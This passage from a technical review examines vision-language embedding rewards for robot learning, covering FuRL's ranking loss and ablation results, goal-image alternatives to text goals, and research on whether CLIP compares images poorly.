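with a margin $\delta$ of 0.1. If the better frame scores 0.25 and the worse one 0.22, the loss is 0.07, and it only reaches zero once the better frame leads by 0.10. The loss depends on differences alone, so an offset has no effect on it, and the margin asks for a lead about three times as wide as the one in our example. After training, the reward along an expert's run generally rose as the arm approached the goal, but it stayed below 1 because nothing in the loss pushes it there.

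The method needs examples of better and worse frames, and it gets them in three ways.

| Frames compared | Frame that should score higher |
|---|---|
| One from a successful attempt, one from a failed attempt | The one from the successful attempt |
| Two from the same successful attempt, 10 steps apart | The later one |
| Two from failed attempts, before any success | The one whose image embedding is nearer to that of a goal photograph |

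The first comparison is a little crude because it counts every frame of a successful attempt as good, including the opening frames, which look just like those of a failure.

To collect its first successes, FuRL uses a second agent that learns from the task reward alone. The two agents take turns controlling the robot arm for 50 to 200 steps at a time, so the second can move the arm away when the first gets stuck in a state with a misleadingly high similarity score. They stop taking turns after collecting 2,500 frames from successful attempts.

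The average success rates over the ten Meta-World tasks show what each part adds. All rows except the first use the LIV encoder.

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 37% |
| With raw similarity | 28% |
| With similarity computed through random, untrained heads | 24% |
| With raw similarity and two agents taking turns | 54% |
| With trained heads as well, but no goal photograph | 70% |
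| Full method | 76% |

Each task had five training runs, and a trained policy either solved its task or didn't, so one run out of fifty changes an average by 2 points. Taking turns added 13 successful runs over raw similarity alone, and the trained heads and the goal photograph together added another 11. The photograph accounted for 3 of those 11, which could easily be luck. The advantage was smaller when the target moved between episodes, with 65% for the full method, 57% for taking turns with raw similarity and 50% for the task reward alone.

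The heads reduce the misalignment between images and text, but they also learn the task's reward. Training uses the task's success signal to decide which frames are good, so the result is partly an ordinary learned reward function that takes CLIP-like embeddings as input. When Fu and colleagues removed the pre-trained representation in an ablation, the agent did worse than with the full method but better than with the task reward alone, so some of the benefit does not depend on image-text training.

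The instruction's role is also unclear. With one task and one instruction, the text head always outputs the same vector, and the image head could in principle learn the whole reward alone. But on the two tasks where the instruction was varied, replacing it with the word "None" usually made learning worse, and a detailed instruction such as "Grab the white handle and open the green drawer" could make learning faster than "Open a drawer" did.

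FuRL therefore loses part of the appeal of a text goal. The designer still needs a way to detect success, and the agent has to succeed before the main part of the loss takes effect. But the heads take little compute to train, and a complete run took about three hours on one graphics card when the agent received the exact state.

### Turning the sentence into a picture

FuRL ranks frames by comparing their image embeddings with that of a goal photograph, which avoids the modality gap. A text goal could be used the same way if it were first converted into an image. An image generator could draw "a humanoid robot kneeling", or a search could retrieve the best match from a collection of photographs. Neither method requires putting the robot in the goal state first.

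Retrieving or generating a goal picture would bring new errors. A search that uses CLIP to pick the photograph still depends on CLIP's image-text similarity, so a sentence that CLIP encodes poorly yields the wrong goal picture. A generated robot would probably differ from the simulated one in its body, surroundings and camera angle. Cui and colleagues found that goal images from the same scene worked better than internet photographs or drawings, and a generated or retrieved picture is more like the last two.

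The offset also gets larger. Write $x_g$ for the embedding of the goal picture and $\mu_x$ for the average embedding of the robot's frames. The reward splits into

$$x(s) \cdot x_g = x(s) \cdot \mu_x + x(s) \cdot (x_g - \mu_x)$$

The reward now includes conformity directly, through the term $x(s) \cdot \mu_x$, which is higher for frames that look typical and does not depend on the goal. With the illustrative centroid length of 0.95 for frames of one robot, two frames have an average similarity of 0.90. If kneeling frames scored 0.93 against a goal picture from the same scene and other frames scored 0.90, a robot that stood still would collect 97% of the return of one that knelt, compared with 88% under the text-goal reward.

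Subtracting the average of some random frames from $x_g$ removes the goal-independent term. If the goal picture is generated, it would probably be better to also generate a picture of the robot standing, with the same generator and similar wording, and subtract that picture's embedding instead. The generator's style and the invented background would then partly cancel, much as the shared words cancel when the reward compares two sentences.

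Modality inversion can turn a sentence into an image-side goal without producing a recognisable picture. It searches for an artificial input to the image encoder whose output is as close as possible to the sentence's embedding. *Cross the Gap* (2025) mainly uses inversion in the other direction, converting one of two images to the text side so that CLIP makes an image-text comparison, the kind it learned in training. On more than fifteen datasets, this did significantly better than comparing the two image embeddings directly. Classification got worse when images were compared with labels converted to the image side, which is the kind of comparison a reward that used an inverted sentence as its goal would make.

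### Did CLIP learn to compare images?

The usual explanation for these results is that CLIP's training never compares two different images. *IsoCLIP* (2026) works this out from the loss. Let $f$ be the image encoder's output and $h$ the text encoder's, before the learned matrices $W_I$ and $W_T$ map them into the shared space. Leaving out the scaling to length one, the two kinds of similarity are

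$$\text{image-text: } f^\top W_I^\top W_T\, h \qquad\qquad \text{image-image: } f^\top W_I^\top W_I\, f'$$

Training adjusts the product $W_I^\top W_T$ using every pairing of an image with a text in the batch. The product $W_I^\top W_I$ appears in the loss only in the calculation of each image embedding's length. So nothing in the loss directly encourages similar embeddings for two pictures of kneeling robots.

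It does so indirectly, because two images that match the same captions have to lie in similar positions relative to those captions. Image embeddings can still differ freely along directions in which captions don't vary. Dhimoïla and colleagues found such image-only directions in all the models they studied. A goal sentence has little weight on these directions, so what they encode, such as a change in the lighting, has little effect on the reward. A goal picture gives them full weight, so avoiding the gap could increase the nuisance variation in the reward.

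Fahim's uniformity terms, AlignCLIP's separation within each modality and the exchanged pairs in xNCE all add the missing image-image comparisons during training. This agrees with *Cross the Gap*, which finds that adding such terms in pre-training, or reducing the gap, makes comparing images with the trained model less of a problem.

Herzog and Wang doubt the explanation that CLIP compares images poorly because its loss has no image-to-image term. In *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, they compared CLIP and SigLIP, which learned only from image-text pairs, with SigLIP 2 and DINO, whose training compares images with images (DINO uses no text). They repeated the measurements that others had offered as signs of intra-modal misalignment, including how similar images of the same class are and how well the models retrieve and classify images. If a supposed sign also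 appears in models trained to compare images, the missing term can't be its cause. For example, SigLIP and SigLIP 2 have nearly identical similarity distributions.

This casts more doubt on the diagnosis than on the measurements. Comparing images through the text side may still work better for another reason, such as discarding image-only detail. Neither set of experiments tests near-identical frames from one environment, which a reward has to compare.

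For agents, the evidence on image goals is limited but not discouraging. Kim and colleagues got comparable results with a photograph or a sentence as the goal when the policy copied an expert, and in FuRL the goal photograph helped the agent only until its first success. The evidence for modality inversion in *Cross the Gap* comes from retrieval and classification, where no agent searches for the model's mistakes.
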